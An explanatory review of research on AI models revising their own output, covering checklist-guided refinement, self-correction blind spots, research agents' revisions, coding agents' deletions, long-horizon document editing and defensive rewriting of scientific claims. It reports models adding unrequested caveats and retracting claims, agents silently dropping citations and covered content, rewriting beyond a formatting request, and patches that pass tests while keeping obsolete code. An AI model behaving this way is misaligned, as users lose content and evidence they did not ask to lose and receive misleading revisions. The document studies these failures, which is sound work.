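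Models also stopped revising early, on average around the third or fourth round, although most of their answers still failed at least one requirement. Among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, proprietary ones stopped sooner than open ones. But the models that kept going longer tended to have lower scores. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had more room to reason, its answers were better overall, but they still improved little from round to round.

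DeepSeek-R1's reasoning shrank by 69.7% after the first round. On one probability problem, the model tried several approaches in round one. By round three, it mostly checked that its existing solution was consistent, and it concluded that no substantive changes were necessary. Such a check can catch a contradiction, but it probably won't reveal that the whole approach is wrong or that the answer leaves something out.

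Law was the main exception. Without guidance, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points there and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0 (about 11 and 7 of the 142 law problems), while gains in science, technology, engineering and maths ranged from -1.2 to 2.5. GPT-5 improved little in law and more in maths and statistics.

Lee and colleagues don't explain the exception, but the law questions suggest a possible reason. In one, a seller backs out of a contract for a lakeside plot and plans to cut down its five old oak trees. Many of the checklist's 15 requirements are standard topics for such a case, including whether the buyer can get a court order to protect the trees and what damages she could claim. A model that can list the usual bar exam topics can check its answer against them and add any it left out. It can't find a subtle error in a proof nearly as easily this way.

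### What the checklist gives away

Lee and colleagues infer that models can refine their answers to some extent but struggle to identify what needs fixing. This inference is open to question because the checklist also reveals what the examiner wanted, which is information the model may have had no other way to get. Their published examples show that the requirements can reveal a lot.

One ecology question lists eight combinations, each consisting of a type of mimicry or other defence, two species and a trait, and asks which three are entirely correct. The checklist includes the answer, since it requires the response to list only the correct ones, "i.e., 1, 4, and 8". A model that gives this answer after reading the checklist hasn't found a fault in its reasoning.

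In a programming puzzle, the model has to work out the running time of the fastest possible program. One checklist item is whether the response replaces a 150-millisecond comparison with a 110-millisecond image classification step, one of the main tricks in the solution. This is a large hint, though not quite the final answer.

In one statistics problem, the model must decide whether six statements are true and give proofs or counterexamples. One requirement is that the response verify that each counterexample satisfies the conditions in the question. A careful writer would do this without a checklist, so a model that adds this check only after seeing the requirement has missed a fault it could have found.

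Many of the requirements probably fall between these extremes. The instructions for creating the checklists asked for items that could apply to any response, but also for detailed items about specific elements or knowledge in the reference answer, so some leakage is hard to avoid.

Huang and colleagues' work on the concept-writing task suggests that a fairer comparison would be to give the model the checklist with the original question and score its first draft. If Gemini's first drafts then scored around 75%, the gain in the checklist test would come from a fuller description of the task. If they scored much lower and later revisions closed the gap, revising would itself be useful. RefineBench doesn't include this comparison.

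Results from other studies are mixed. Gemini 3 Flash repaired most planted faults without a hint, but a model can recognize faults of that kind from the question and answer alone. In *Seq@K*, critiques written without access to the requirements didn't help. Both results are consistent with the idea that models find many faults when they have the information to recognize them, but miss far more when the fault is an omission they could identify only from the examiner's list.

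But missing information probably isn't the whole explanation. *Agent-as-Peer-Debriefer* (2026) compares ways to improve a codebook, which is a list of themes researchers use to label interviews or other texts. On one measure in one dataset, GPT-5 scored 70.6 both before and after plain self-refinement. It scored 82.4 when it reviewed the codebook from a theoretical perspective, and 88.2 when it used a perspective focused on the data. A perspective reveals much less than a list of the correct themes, so some of the gain may come from directing the model's attention. The advantage was less consistent on other measures and datasets, and plain self-refinement improved some of those scores too.

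It is therefore safer to attribute Gemini's 44.5-point gain to both knowing what the examiner wanted and knowing where to look. When someone types "make this better", the result may be equally disappointing whether the model didn't know the requirements or knew them and overlooked a failure. The person can address the first problem by stating the requirements at the start, but the second requires a better way for the model to check its work.

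### When the error is in the model's own text

A model may also overlook an error because the error appears in its own output. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by putting the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply and keeping everything else the same. In the simplest example, the question "What is 1 + 1?" is followed by the answer 3. The model corrected that answer when it was in the user's message, but when it was in the model's own reply, the model ended the reply without correcting it.

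Tsui did this with 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school maths solutions with inserted errors, and 448 solutions containing real errors that other models had made. The size of the "blind spot" is

1 - (accuracy with the error in the model's text / accuracy with the error in the user's text).

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its success rate when an error is in its own text rather than the user's. A model that reaches the right answer 60% of the time when the error is in the user's text and 15% of the time when it is in its own has a blind spot of 1 - 15/60, or 75%. Tsui found an average blind spot of 64.5% across 14 open models without extended reasoning, and one of 41.4% in Claude Sonnet 4.

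These models could evidently correct many of the errors, since they corrected them in the user's text. Tsui traces the difference to training. The example answers used to train ordinary chat models are mostly polished, so they rarely show a writer making a mistake and then correcting it. In several popular collections of such answers, the median number of words and phrases like "wait", "however" and "hold on" was zero. In two collections produced by reasoning models, it was 30 and 170. When Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of this second kind, its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average across the models.

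One reason not to apply the 64.5% directly to vague feedback is that nobody asked the model to check its reply in these tests. The model only had the chance to continue after the error, whereas even a vague request for revision prompts it to look again.

Second, the main figure comes from errors that Tsui inserted. When the models were shown their own real errors as someone else's text, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the errors a model could have caught in its own output. The model may not know enough to catch the rest, and attributing the text to someone else won't help with that.

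Chen and colleagues ran an experiment closer to a vague request for revision, because they did ask the model to check its work. They proceeded as follows:

1. The model worked on a problem, and the researchers inserted a false claim into its reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96.
2. They let the model continue for two turns and kept only the problems where it didn't correct the claim.
3. They told it to audit its reasoning and correct any intermediate result that looked wrong. In some versions, they also repeated the claim, word for word, as a user message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory.
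4. Another model judged whether the reply explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

The experiment covered 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. In 10 of them, at least one of the new labels produced a statistically significant increase, and the best label added between 23 and 93 percentage points. On maths problems, Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the claim when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but rejected it 86.7% of the time when it also appeared as a memory entry. Claude Sonnet 4's rejection rate rose from 53.3% to 93.3%.

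To test whether the repeated claim worked simply by pointing the model to the right place, the researchers repeated it inside the model's own reasoning. For Qwen2.5-72B, this raised the rate only from 16.7% to 23.3%, while the memory label raised it to 70.0%.

Vague warnings were even less useful than the plain request to audit. Qwen identified the false claim 3.3% of the time when the researchers told it that its previous thoughts might contain errors, and never when they told it that its intermediate arithmetic might be wrong.

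The claim's supposed author explains only part of the label's effect. Replacing the word "memory" with a meaningless string of letters, while keeping the claim in a system message, lowered Qwen's rate to 30.0%. Putting the claim in plain square brackets, with no new role, worked about as well, at 33.3%. So some of the improvement came from setting the claim apart from the surrounding text, and much of the rest depended on the label's meaning.

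The study also measures whether models identify the error, which is narrower than successful revision. After the plain audit request, Qwen identified the false claim only 16.7% of the time but gave the correct final answer 76.7% of the time, often by redoing the calculation without mentioning the mistake. Relabelling the claim had no statistically significant effect on final answers. A correct answer may be enough for a maths problem, but a report with a correct conclusion can still contain a wrong figure.

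Reasoning models show less of this problem. Tsui found that their blind spot was small or even negative, and DeepSeek-R1 rejected the false claim in all 57 of its trials in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. There are exceptions, such as Qwen3-30B, which gained 30 points from the memory label even with reasoning on. But the two models with the highest unguided scores on RefineBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, are reasoning models, so reviewing their own text probably explains little of their failure to improve it. They more likely lacked information about what the examiner wanted, or couldn't tell that their answer was wrong.

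## Deletion and the loss of good content

Models do lose good content when they revise, but in the closest test so far they lost less of it after a vague request than after a specific one. One might expect vague feedback to cause a lot of deletion, because a model that can't find the fault in a passage can still get rid of the complaint by cutting the passage. In computer code, models often keep lines they should remove.

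### What research agents lose when they revise

The closest test is Mr Dre, the set of experiments in which Chen and colleagues had research agents revise long cited reports. Five agents answered 266 research questions. Each question has an expert checklist, with an average of 13 to 26 requirements depending on the collection it comes from. After writing a report, the agent received one of three messages:

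- A vague request: "Please reflect on your current report and revise it."
- Content feedback about one requirement the report had failed, which a language model turned into a natural comment. One such comment praised a report's account of one gene pathway and asked how the same protein affects other important genes.
- A formatting request, such as adding a glossary or putting key terms in bold, which shouldn't affect the content at all.

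GPT-4.1-mini scored each requirement before and after the revision as 0 (absent), 0.5 (partly covered) or 1 (fully covered). Coverage is the average of these scores, weighted by importance. The break rate is the fraction of requirements scoring above 0 before the revision whose score then fell. It excludes a few requirements that penalize unwanted content.

Suppose a report has ten equally important requirements and covers six fully, two partly and two not at all, for a coverage of 70%. The agent adds one of the missing items, but reduces one full treatment to a partial one and drops one of the partial ones. Coverage is still 70%, but two of the eight requirements the report had covered are now broken, a break rate of 25%. The break rate isn't purely a measure of deletion, because a requirement counts as broken whether the report loses all or only some of the material.

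Each cell in the table below shows the change in coverage, in percentage points, followed by the break rate. The coverage figures are simple averages over the three question collections.

| Agent | Vague request | One missing item | Formatting request |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | -2.1 / 14.9% | -5.9 / 29.7% | -3.2 / 14.8% |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | -5.9 / 20.5% | -10.1 / 34.3% | -14.5 / 27.8% |
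| LangChain Open Deep Research | +3.6 / 8.5% | -8.5 / 38.6% | -6.4 / 23.9% |
| Tongyi Deep Research | -0.3 / 9.9% | -5.0 / 31.5% | -7.4 / 23.2% |
| DR Tulu | -0.5 / 11.4% | +0.3 / 23.5% | -2.1 / 14.0% |

Coverage fell for four of the five agents after the vague request, but the drops for Tongyi and DR Tulu were tiny and not statistically significant. Tongyi's coverage worsened on about a tenth of what it had covered and improved by almost as much elsewhere.

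When the feedback named a missing item, the agents added it more than 90% of the time, but they also broke an average of 31.5% of the requirements they had already covered. Coverage usually fell because these losses outweighed the gain. On a checklist of 14 equally weighted requirements, one new item adds at most about 7 points. If the report already covered eight requirements, a 31.5% break rate means that two or three of them got worse.

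Even the formatting requests led to lost content. In one case, the agent was asked only to vary the sentence length in a profile of the software company Palantir, but it rewrote the company's history in a punchier style and left out the last paragraph.

Agents also undid their own earlier repairs. When Chen and colleagues kept giving new content feedback, Sonar's first revision satisfied 90% of the requests. Its third satisfied only 66% of all the requests made up to that point, although it still had the earlier feedback.

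### Missing citations and replaced claims

Chen and colleagues also counted the factual claims in each report, which checks more directly whether the agents were simply cutting text. They left out Tongyi, which isn't trained to cite sources. After the vague request, the average number of claims fell by about 3% for OpenAI's agent and 1% for DR Tulu, and rose by 17% for LangChain's. Only Sonar made a large cut, from 153 claims to about 123.

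Sonar's more serious loss was its citations. After the vague request, 68% of its reports had none, and the average number of cited claims fell from 126 to about 25. Most of the claims were still there, but the reader could no longer check them. Neither a checklist of topics nor a quick look at the report's length would reveal this.

The other agents that cite sources had a milder version of the problem. After the vague request, the share of cited claims that their sources supported fell for all of them in all three collections. A revision can look like an improvement and still weaken the evidence. LangChain's agent covered more of the checklist after revising and made about 11 more claims per report, but cited sources supported fewer than two of the additional claims.

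After content feedback, LangChain's agent broke 38.6% of the requirements it had covered, yet its reports contained slightly more claims than before. DR Tulu's reports also grew a little while losing covered material, so both agents were mostly replacing content.

### Why the specific request did more damage

Every agent broke more after content feedback than after the vague request, with averages of 31.5% and 13.0%, so vagueness alone can't explain the loss of content. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern when they ran o3-deep-research, presumably a stronger model than the o4-mini version in the main test, on ten questions. It broke 4.6% after the vague request and 19.1% after content feedback. Ten questions are too few for a good estimate, but the result gives no sign that the pattern is limited to the weaker agents.

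Chen and colleagues suggest that specific targets lead to more aggressive edits. This is plausible, since a model that detects no faults in its report is unlikely to change it, and the models in RefineBench often stopped revising while their answers still had faults. But Chen and colleagues infer this from the break rates rather than from a measurement of how much text each agent changed. It also doesn't fit well with their finding that the break rate fell when the feedback named several missing items instead of one.

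Another possibility is that the agents write a new report instead of editing the old one. The claim counts fit this explanation, since a new report of similar length could easily include different material. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, found something similar with short answers. They gave models a question and a first answer, with no new information, and let them keep or revise the answer. On multiple-choice maths questions, revising was statistically indistinguishable from answering from scratch for four of the five main models, and slightly worse for the other. People under the same conditions improved from 83% to 88% correct.

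That experiment used mostly older models and had no documents to preserve. Research agents can also search the web, so a second attempt may bring in new information. Still, if a second draft is partly a fresh attempt, it will miss some things the first draft happened to include. It would be useful to have each agent answer the original question twice without feedback and count the requirements that only the first report covers. Chen and colleagues don't report this comparison.

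An agent could write a new report after either message, so rewriting alone doesn't explain why the vague request did less damage. Perhaps the agent treats content feedback as a new research question, and the new report focuses more on it. In one published example, a report on the DeepSeek models opened with a section on the V3 model, and the feedback asked for more about the strengths of another model, R1. The revised report opened with R1, its source list shrank from 34 entries to 20, and the citations disappeared from the text shown. If this is common, feedback that names several gaps would bring the report back towards the full question, which could explain why the break rate fell, though nobody has tested this directly.

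Some of the breaks must be errors by the grading model. The break rate counts only changes for the worse, so random mistakes raise it instead of canceling out. To check the grader, two of the researchers reviewed 30 requirements that it had marked as covered in the first report and broken in the second. They agreed with 95.8% of its verdicts, so most of those breaks were probably real. But all 30 came from revisions after content or formatting feedback. Grading errors could make up a larger share of the breaks after the vague request, where the break rate was lower. They're unlikely to explain the whole gap between the rates, since the same grader scored all three kinds of revision.

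The request to reflect and revise is vague but contains no criticism, so its results don't show that vague criticism is safe. A comment like "this section is not convincing" gives the model a reason to change the section without saying what to keep. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test ambiguous or contradictory feedback of the kind real users give, and they expect it to be harder for agents. Vague criticism could well do more damage than the neutral request, but that is still a guess.

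### Models that won't delete code

*To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) found what looks like the opposite problem in programming. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, each with the patch (a list of lines to add and remove) that a human developer wrote to solve it. It compared the developers' patches with those of five coding agents on 197 tasks where all five agents' code passed the tests.

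On an average task, the agents made between 65.2% (Kimi-K2) and 71.7% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the developer's deletions. They had usually found the right place to look. The agents edited the correct file for more than 92% of the lines the developer deleted, but removed the exact line only 44.6% to 51.6% of the time. (This percentage is lower than the average for a task because it gives more weight to tasks with many deletions.)

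The agents often kept the old code and added a condition to route the program around it, rather than deleting it. In one example, the developer removed an obsolete statement, while the model left it under an "else". About 29% of the patches that passed the tests followed this pattern, which Ebrahimi and colleagues call Guard-and-Go.

The tests rarely check whether a patch removes obsolete code. When Ebrahimi and colleagues added that check to 34 tasks that involved a lot of deletion, the success rate of four newer models fell from 63.2% to 41.9%. Some of the patches that failed may still be acceptable, because the check requires the removal that the developer chose, and a bug can have more than one good fix.

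### When deletion is the whole task

Ebrahimi and colleagues built CanItDelete, a set of 200 tasks from real projects in which the only correct edit is to delete code. The model gets the whole file and a short request, typically about eight words. A program checks that all the unwanted code is gone and that everything else still works. The tasks are deliberately difficult. The typical file has about 1,550 lines, and the model has to remove 34 of them from at least three separate places.

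The success rates of the twelve models were:

| Model | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 67% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 67% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65% |
| GPT-5 | 62% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 48% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25% |
| Qwen3-30B | 18% |

In about 70% of the failures, some of the unwanted code was still there. The exceptions were GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2, which usually removed all of it but also deleted other code or made changes that nobody had requested.

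Ebrahimi and colleagues then gave five of the models progressively more help. They first added an instruction to remove the code completely, with no workarounds, then named the functions or regions involved, and finally supplied the exact lines. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed correctly. Claude's figures cover only 173 tasks because some of its responses failed for technical reasons.

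| Model | Short request | Told to delete fully | Given the regions | Given the exact lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6 | 79.8 | 82.7 | 97.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.0 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 80.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 73.5 | 87.5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 67.0 | 67.0 | 68.5 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.0 | 27.5 | 27.0 | 56.5 |

Telling the models more firmly to delete made almost no difference, because they already treated the feedback as a request to remove something. Only specifying the exact lines to delete helped all five, which suggests that the main difficulty was working out where each deletion should begin and end. Even a comment that names the right function can be too vague to show this.

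The models still made mistakes when given the exact lines to remove. GPT-5.6 Sol almost stopped leaving unwanted code behind, but in 16.5% of tasks it removed all of that code and spoiled something else, about as often as with the short request. Qwen3-235B did this in 26.0% of tasks, up from 20.5% with the short request, and left some of the unwanted code in place in another 17.5%.

The study has weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the requests and was also one of the models tested. Some models may have seen the finished code during training, because it comes from popular public projects. The high failure rates wouldn't apply to simple deletions, since the researchers chose the 200 hardest tasks by file size, number of deleted lines and number of separate places to edit.

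### Keeping too much and losing too much

Distinguishing deliberate deletion from failure to carry text over helps reconcile the two sets of results. An agent that rewrites a whole report must reproduce every sentence it wants to keep, so it can lose a paragraph without ever judging it to be bad. A patch leaves any line it doesn't mention unchanged, so obsolete code stays in the file unless the model decides to remove it.

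A single revision can keep a weak claim and lose a useful fact. For example, given the paragraph about the library's longer opening hours and the comment "this section is not convincing", a model might keep the disputed sentence but weaken it to "the longer hours may have caused the rise", and drop the 18 per cent figure while rewriting the rest. The added "may" resembles the extra condition in Guard-and-Go, since both leave the questionable material in place and add something around it. This is only an analogy, and neither case is the same as deliberately retracting a claim under criticism.

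The tests that researchers use may also encourage models to keep code. If a coding agent removes a line the program needs, a test will probably fail, but if it leaves an obsolete line, the tests usually still pass. Ebrahimi and colleagues think training doesn't reinforce deletion enough. In a small trial, they added examples of deletion to one model's training. The share of tasks in which it left unwanted code fell from 80.4% to 66.5%, but the share in which it deleted too much rose from 10.6% to 16.8%.

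The format can't fully explain these errors, because some models in CanItDelete left code behind on some tasks and cut too much on others. And a research agent could edit its report by replacing only the affected paragraph. Chen and colleagues tested two of their agents and found that handing the revision to a separate model reduced the break rate after content feedback to about 10%, so at least some of the loss depends on how the system carries out the edit.

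### Losses over long editing jobs

Models can also damage a document when the instructions are precise, especially over a long series of edits. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes and music notation. Every edit in their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, comes with another that reverses it. For example, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then, in a new session, merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any meaningful difference is an error.

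A program compares the meaning of the two versions and scores how much of the original content survived, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. In a recipe, for example, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score considerably, but changing it to 0.2 kg does not. The table shows these scores.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 |
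| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 |

The damage usually came in a few large failures. Documents often survived an edit and its reversal almost intact, then lost 10 points or more in a later pair. These sudden drops made up more than 80% of the damage for every model. A user who checks the first few edits and finds them clean could therefore wrongly expect later ones to be clean too. Longer documents also lost more. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000.

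Laban and colleagues separate deletion from corruption, where items are present but wrong, by counting the items in each document. If a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 95 and scores 80, they attribute 5 points of the loss to deletion and 15 to corruption. By this measure, deletion caused 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

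This method probably underestimates deletion, because the count doesn't change when a model drops one entry and invents another. A separate analysis that sorted individual failures by type still attributed only 28% of Opus 4.6's failures to deletion. Better models seem to delete less and alter more, which makes the damage harder to spot because the document still looks complete.

Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models basic software tools, which let a model change one part of a file without rewriting the rest. All four did worse with the tools than without them, by an average of 6 points after 20 edits. But the models made little use of the option to edit locally. Even GPT-5.4, which relied most on running code, wrote files out directly about half the time. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether local edits would have prevented the losses.

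Laban and colleagues excluded requests such as "improve the writing style" because no instruction can reverse them exactly. Their results show that content can disappear when the instructions are clear, but not whether vague requests are worse. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test and points out that commercial systems can add checks that reduce the damage. It also notes that Python code lost less than 1% on average. The tested models are from spring 2026 or earlier, and current models would probably do better. GPT-5.4 kept about five times as much of the content as the tested version of GPT-4o, which came out only 16 months earlier.

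Other studies also find losses when models edit existing text. In *DocOps* (2026), agents that edited documents in their original file formats did substantially worse on longer tasks and on tasks that required preserving more of the existing structure. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) used 23 model versions to rewrite scientific abstracts. The rewrites stayed close to the originals in meaning, but some of the numbers and capitalized terms disappeared. These omissions could be harmless or could remove a key result, and the study doesn't estimate how often the substance changed.

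### Why nobody notices

A model checking a text can easily overlook missing content. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight versions of an AI judge on clinical notes, each paired with a copy that contained a planted error. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling the two apart when the error was added or altered content, but 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. The best judge scored 0.69 when a fact had been removed completely, but did little better than chance when the note had stated the fact twice and one mention remained.

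Mr Dre's grader can spot missing content more easily than a model that only rereads its revised report, because the grader checks for one named requirement at a time. The model has no such list, and the revised text doesn't show where a paragraph was deleted.

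## Added caveats and weakened claims

A model can also respond to possible criticism by keeping a claim but weakening it. Liao and colleagues call this defensive writing when nothing in the model's input supports the change. They found that it depends heavily on the wording of the request. Models add almost no caveats when asked to polish a paragraph, but many when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns.

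### Counting caveats and tracking claims

The study used 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that first appeared before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so no chatbot had helped to write them. The paragraphs averaged 128 words. Each paragraph compared the work with earlier research, stated its contributions, analyzed results or discussed what they meant. Twelve models, including eight versions of GPT, revised each paragraph. The main prompt asked for a revision that "holds up under peer review".

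Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then compared each sentence of the revision with the original paragraph. It counted three kinds of sentence as ungrounded qualifications:

- a statement that the results don't show something, such as "these gains do not by themselves establish that..."
- a doubt, limitation or missing check that the original doesn't mention
- a restriction to "the evaluated settings" that doesn't name the settings

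The main measure is the number of these sentences per 100 words:

100 × (sentences with an ungrounded qualification / total words).

A 150-word paragraph with two of them scores 1.33. The authors' own paragraphs averaged 0.04, or about one such sentence in 2,500 words.

The same model also listed the authors' claims and recorded what happened to each one. Here is how it would classify revisions of "The longer hours caused the rise", the claim from the library example:

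| Status | Possible revision |
|---|---|
| Kept | The rise was a result of the longer hours. |
| Softened (weakened) | The longer hours may have contributed to the rise. |
| Softened (narrowed) | In the autumn studied, the longer hours caused the rise. |
| Retracted | The figures do not establish that the longer hours caused the rise. |

A revision can also strengthen a claim or drop it. If it does several things to the same claim, the most drastic one counts.

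To check the sentence labels, the researchers planted 441 sentences of known types in the original paragraphs. The labeling model caught 97% of the planted qualifications and wrongly flagged 6% of the ordinary claims and grounded limitations. It was less reliable on retractions. In a sample of 762 claims, it found 11 retractions while two other models found 17 each, and the three often disagreed about which claims had been retracted. All three found the most retractions in revisions by GPT-6-astra, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages.

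### Which models and requests produce caveats

The first two columns of numbers show ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, and the last two show the percentage of claims softened or retracted under the peer-review prompt.

| Model | Polish | Peer review | Softened | Retracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.02 | 15 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 14 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 15 | 0.6 |
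| GPT-5.2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 24 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 20 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 28 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.02 | 0.31 | 27 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6-astra | 0.03 | 0.94 | 38 | 7.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 15 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 12 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.06 | 0.05 | 8 | 0.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 17 | 1.0 |

When asked only to polish, every model stayed close to the authors' own rate. Under the peer-review prompt, newer GPT versions added more caveats, and GPT-6-astra was the only model that often retracted claims. It retracted at least one claim in about 40% of the paragraphs that analyzed results.

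One of those paragraphs was about ALTI, a method for finding which parts of an input a model relied on. The authors wrote that it beat other methods "across every different configuration", and they attributed one pattern in the results to some datasets being simpler. GPT-5.5 limited the first claim to "the evaluated configurations". GPT-6-astra made a similar change and also rejected the explanation, writing that the comparisons "do not establish that shorter inputs are inherently easier to interpret".

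The models' settings may explain some of the differences. The GPT versions from 5.1 onwards ran with high reasoning effort, while Claude Opus 5.5 ran without extended thinking in this comparison. In a later test with a similar peer-review prompt, Claude used extended thinking and still added only 0.11 caveats per 100 words, compared with 0.77 for GPT-6-astra.

Liao and colleagues then varied the request for six of the models. The table shows the percentage of claims softened, followed by the percentage retracted, for three of them.

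| Request | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6-astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 9 / 0.0 | 9 / 0.2 | 3 / 0.2 |
| Polish a conference submission | 11 / 0.2 | 11 / 0.0 | 7 / 0.2 |
| Maximize the chance of acceptance | 15 / 0.2 | 20 / 0.8 | 12 / 0.2 |
| Make it hold up under peer review | 29 / 0.2 | 33 / 6.0 | 15 / 0.2 |
| The same, with a warning that reviewers are harsh | 27 / 0.0 | 33 / 5.8 | 14 / 0.6 |
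| Address the concerns a reviewer is likely to raise | 30 / 0.8 | 33 / 9.5 | 15 / 1.1 |

The last request also produced the most ungrounded qualifications, and it was the only one in the table that led GPT-4o to add any. This request implies that the paragraph has weaknesses but leaves the model to guess what they are. The prospect of rejection seems to matter less, since asking the model to maximize the chance of acceptance had a much smaller effect.

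The models also added caveats when the prompt didn't mention reviewers. When asked for a "scientifically accurate" paragraph, GPT-6-astra added 0.61 caveats per 100 words, about 80% of its rate under the peer-review prompt. GPT-5.5 and Claude added about as many as they did under the peer-review prompt. Asking for each claim to be as strong as the evidence warrants lowered GPT-6-astra's rate to 0.39 but made no real difference to GPT-5.5's. Both prompts still said that the paper was for a leading conference, so the prospect of review may still have influenced the models. But mentioning a conference can't explain the caveats by itself, because asking the models to polish a conference submission didn't produce them.

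It is hard to predict how a model will interpret "make this better." If it takes the phrase as a request for smoother prose, the polishing results suggest that it will leave the claims mostly intact. If it takes the phrase as a sign that the argument is weak, it may start adding caveats.

Similar changes appear outside computer science papers. In a user study, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 2026) found that heavy reliance on language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question the writer was supposed to answer. Chang (*A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections*, 2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol expand 25 short business drafts into formal reports, which another model judged to contain 59 new defensive statements. One draft set a target of cutting processing time from 14 days to five. The report added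 that delivering the technology alone wouldn't prove the project had met its objectives, although nobody had suggested it would.

Chang's variations on the prompt suggest that the model was answering objections it had imagined. Telling it to avoid defensive writing cut the new defensive statements to 7. Telling it that it didn't need to consider doubts or claims absent from the draft cut them to 1, and the reports kept more of the original claims. In another trial, Chang listed possible objections for the model, with the probability that a reader would raise each one, and told it to ignore the unlikely ones. The model still responded to an objection that had only a 10% chance of being raised. This is a small study with a single AI judge, but the result is consistent with the effect of mentioning a reviewer's concerns.

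### When the model reviews its own paragraph

Liao and colleagues also replaced the vague request with a written critique. In each round, the model acted as a peer reviewer, listed the paragraph's main weaknesses, and revised it to address them. The next round started from the revised version. Four models went through three rounds, and the researchers compared every version with the authors' original.

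The table shows what happened to the authors' claims, as percentages. The last column is the share of claims that were not softened, retracted or dropped in the final version.

| Model | Retracted, round 1 | Retracted, round 3 | Dropped, round 1 | Dropped, round 3 | Intact, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.8 | 10.2 | 7 | 27 | 35 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 18.3 | 19.1 | 9 | 30 | 27 |
| GPT-6-astra | 25.3 | 17.4 | 8 | 30 | 28 |
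| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.2 | 4.6 | 9 | 24 | 47 |

In the first round, the three GPT versions retracted 11 to 25% of the claims. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-sol almost never retracted claims when they revised without a critique. In one paper, "this network has better stability properties" became "we therefore do not claim that the proposed formulation has better stability properties". Under the same procedure, Claude also added caveats but retracted only 1.2% of the claims in the first round.

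GPT-6-astra's retraction rate fell after the first round, but by round three, 30% of the claims were missing altogether. The researchers read 12 of the claims dropped in the later rounds. The model had replaced about a third of them with disclaimers. About half had disappeared when it rewrote the paragraph as definitions and statements of scope, because the review had asked for more precision.

The paragraphs also grew to two or three times their original length, so the number of caveats per 100 words can be misleading. GPT-6-astra's rate fell from 1.87 to 1.67 between the first and third rounds, while the average number of caveats per paragraph rose from 4.6 to 5.2. When models only polished the paragraph for three rounds, its length hardly changed, and they retracted less than 1% of the claims.

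The instructions partly explain these results. The model had to address the review without adding results, numbers, analyses or citations. Faced with a request for an experiment, it could only admit that the experiment was missing, weaken the claim or ignore the request. Doubts from the review also counted as ungrounded, because the model had raised them itself. Some added caveats were therefore almost inevitable. The difference in retractions is more informative, because Claude had the same instructions and rarely retracted claims.

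### Whether the model was right to retreat

Some authors overstate their results, so a model that weakens their claims may be improving the paper. To test this, two PhD students read the full papers behind a set of revisions that GPT-6-astra made when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. The students independently judged 58 claims without knowing which model or prompt had produced the revisions. The automatic tracker had marked 46 of the claims as retracted.

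Both students called 18 of the changes retractions. They agreed that 13 were warranted and one was unnecessary, but didn't agree on either verdict for the other four. Eight of the 18 retracted claims were overstated or contradicted by the paper's results, and another eight were explanations that the results neither confirmed nor refuted. There was no retracted claim that both students considered properly supported, which is good evidence that the retractions weren't random.

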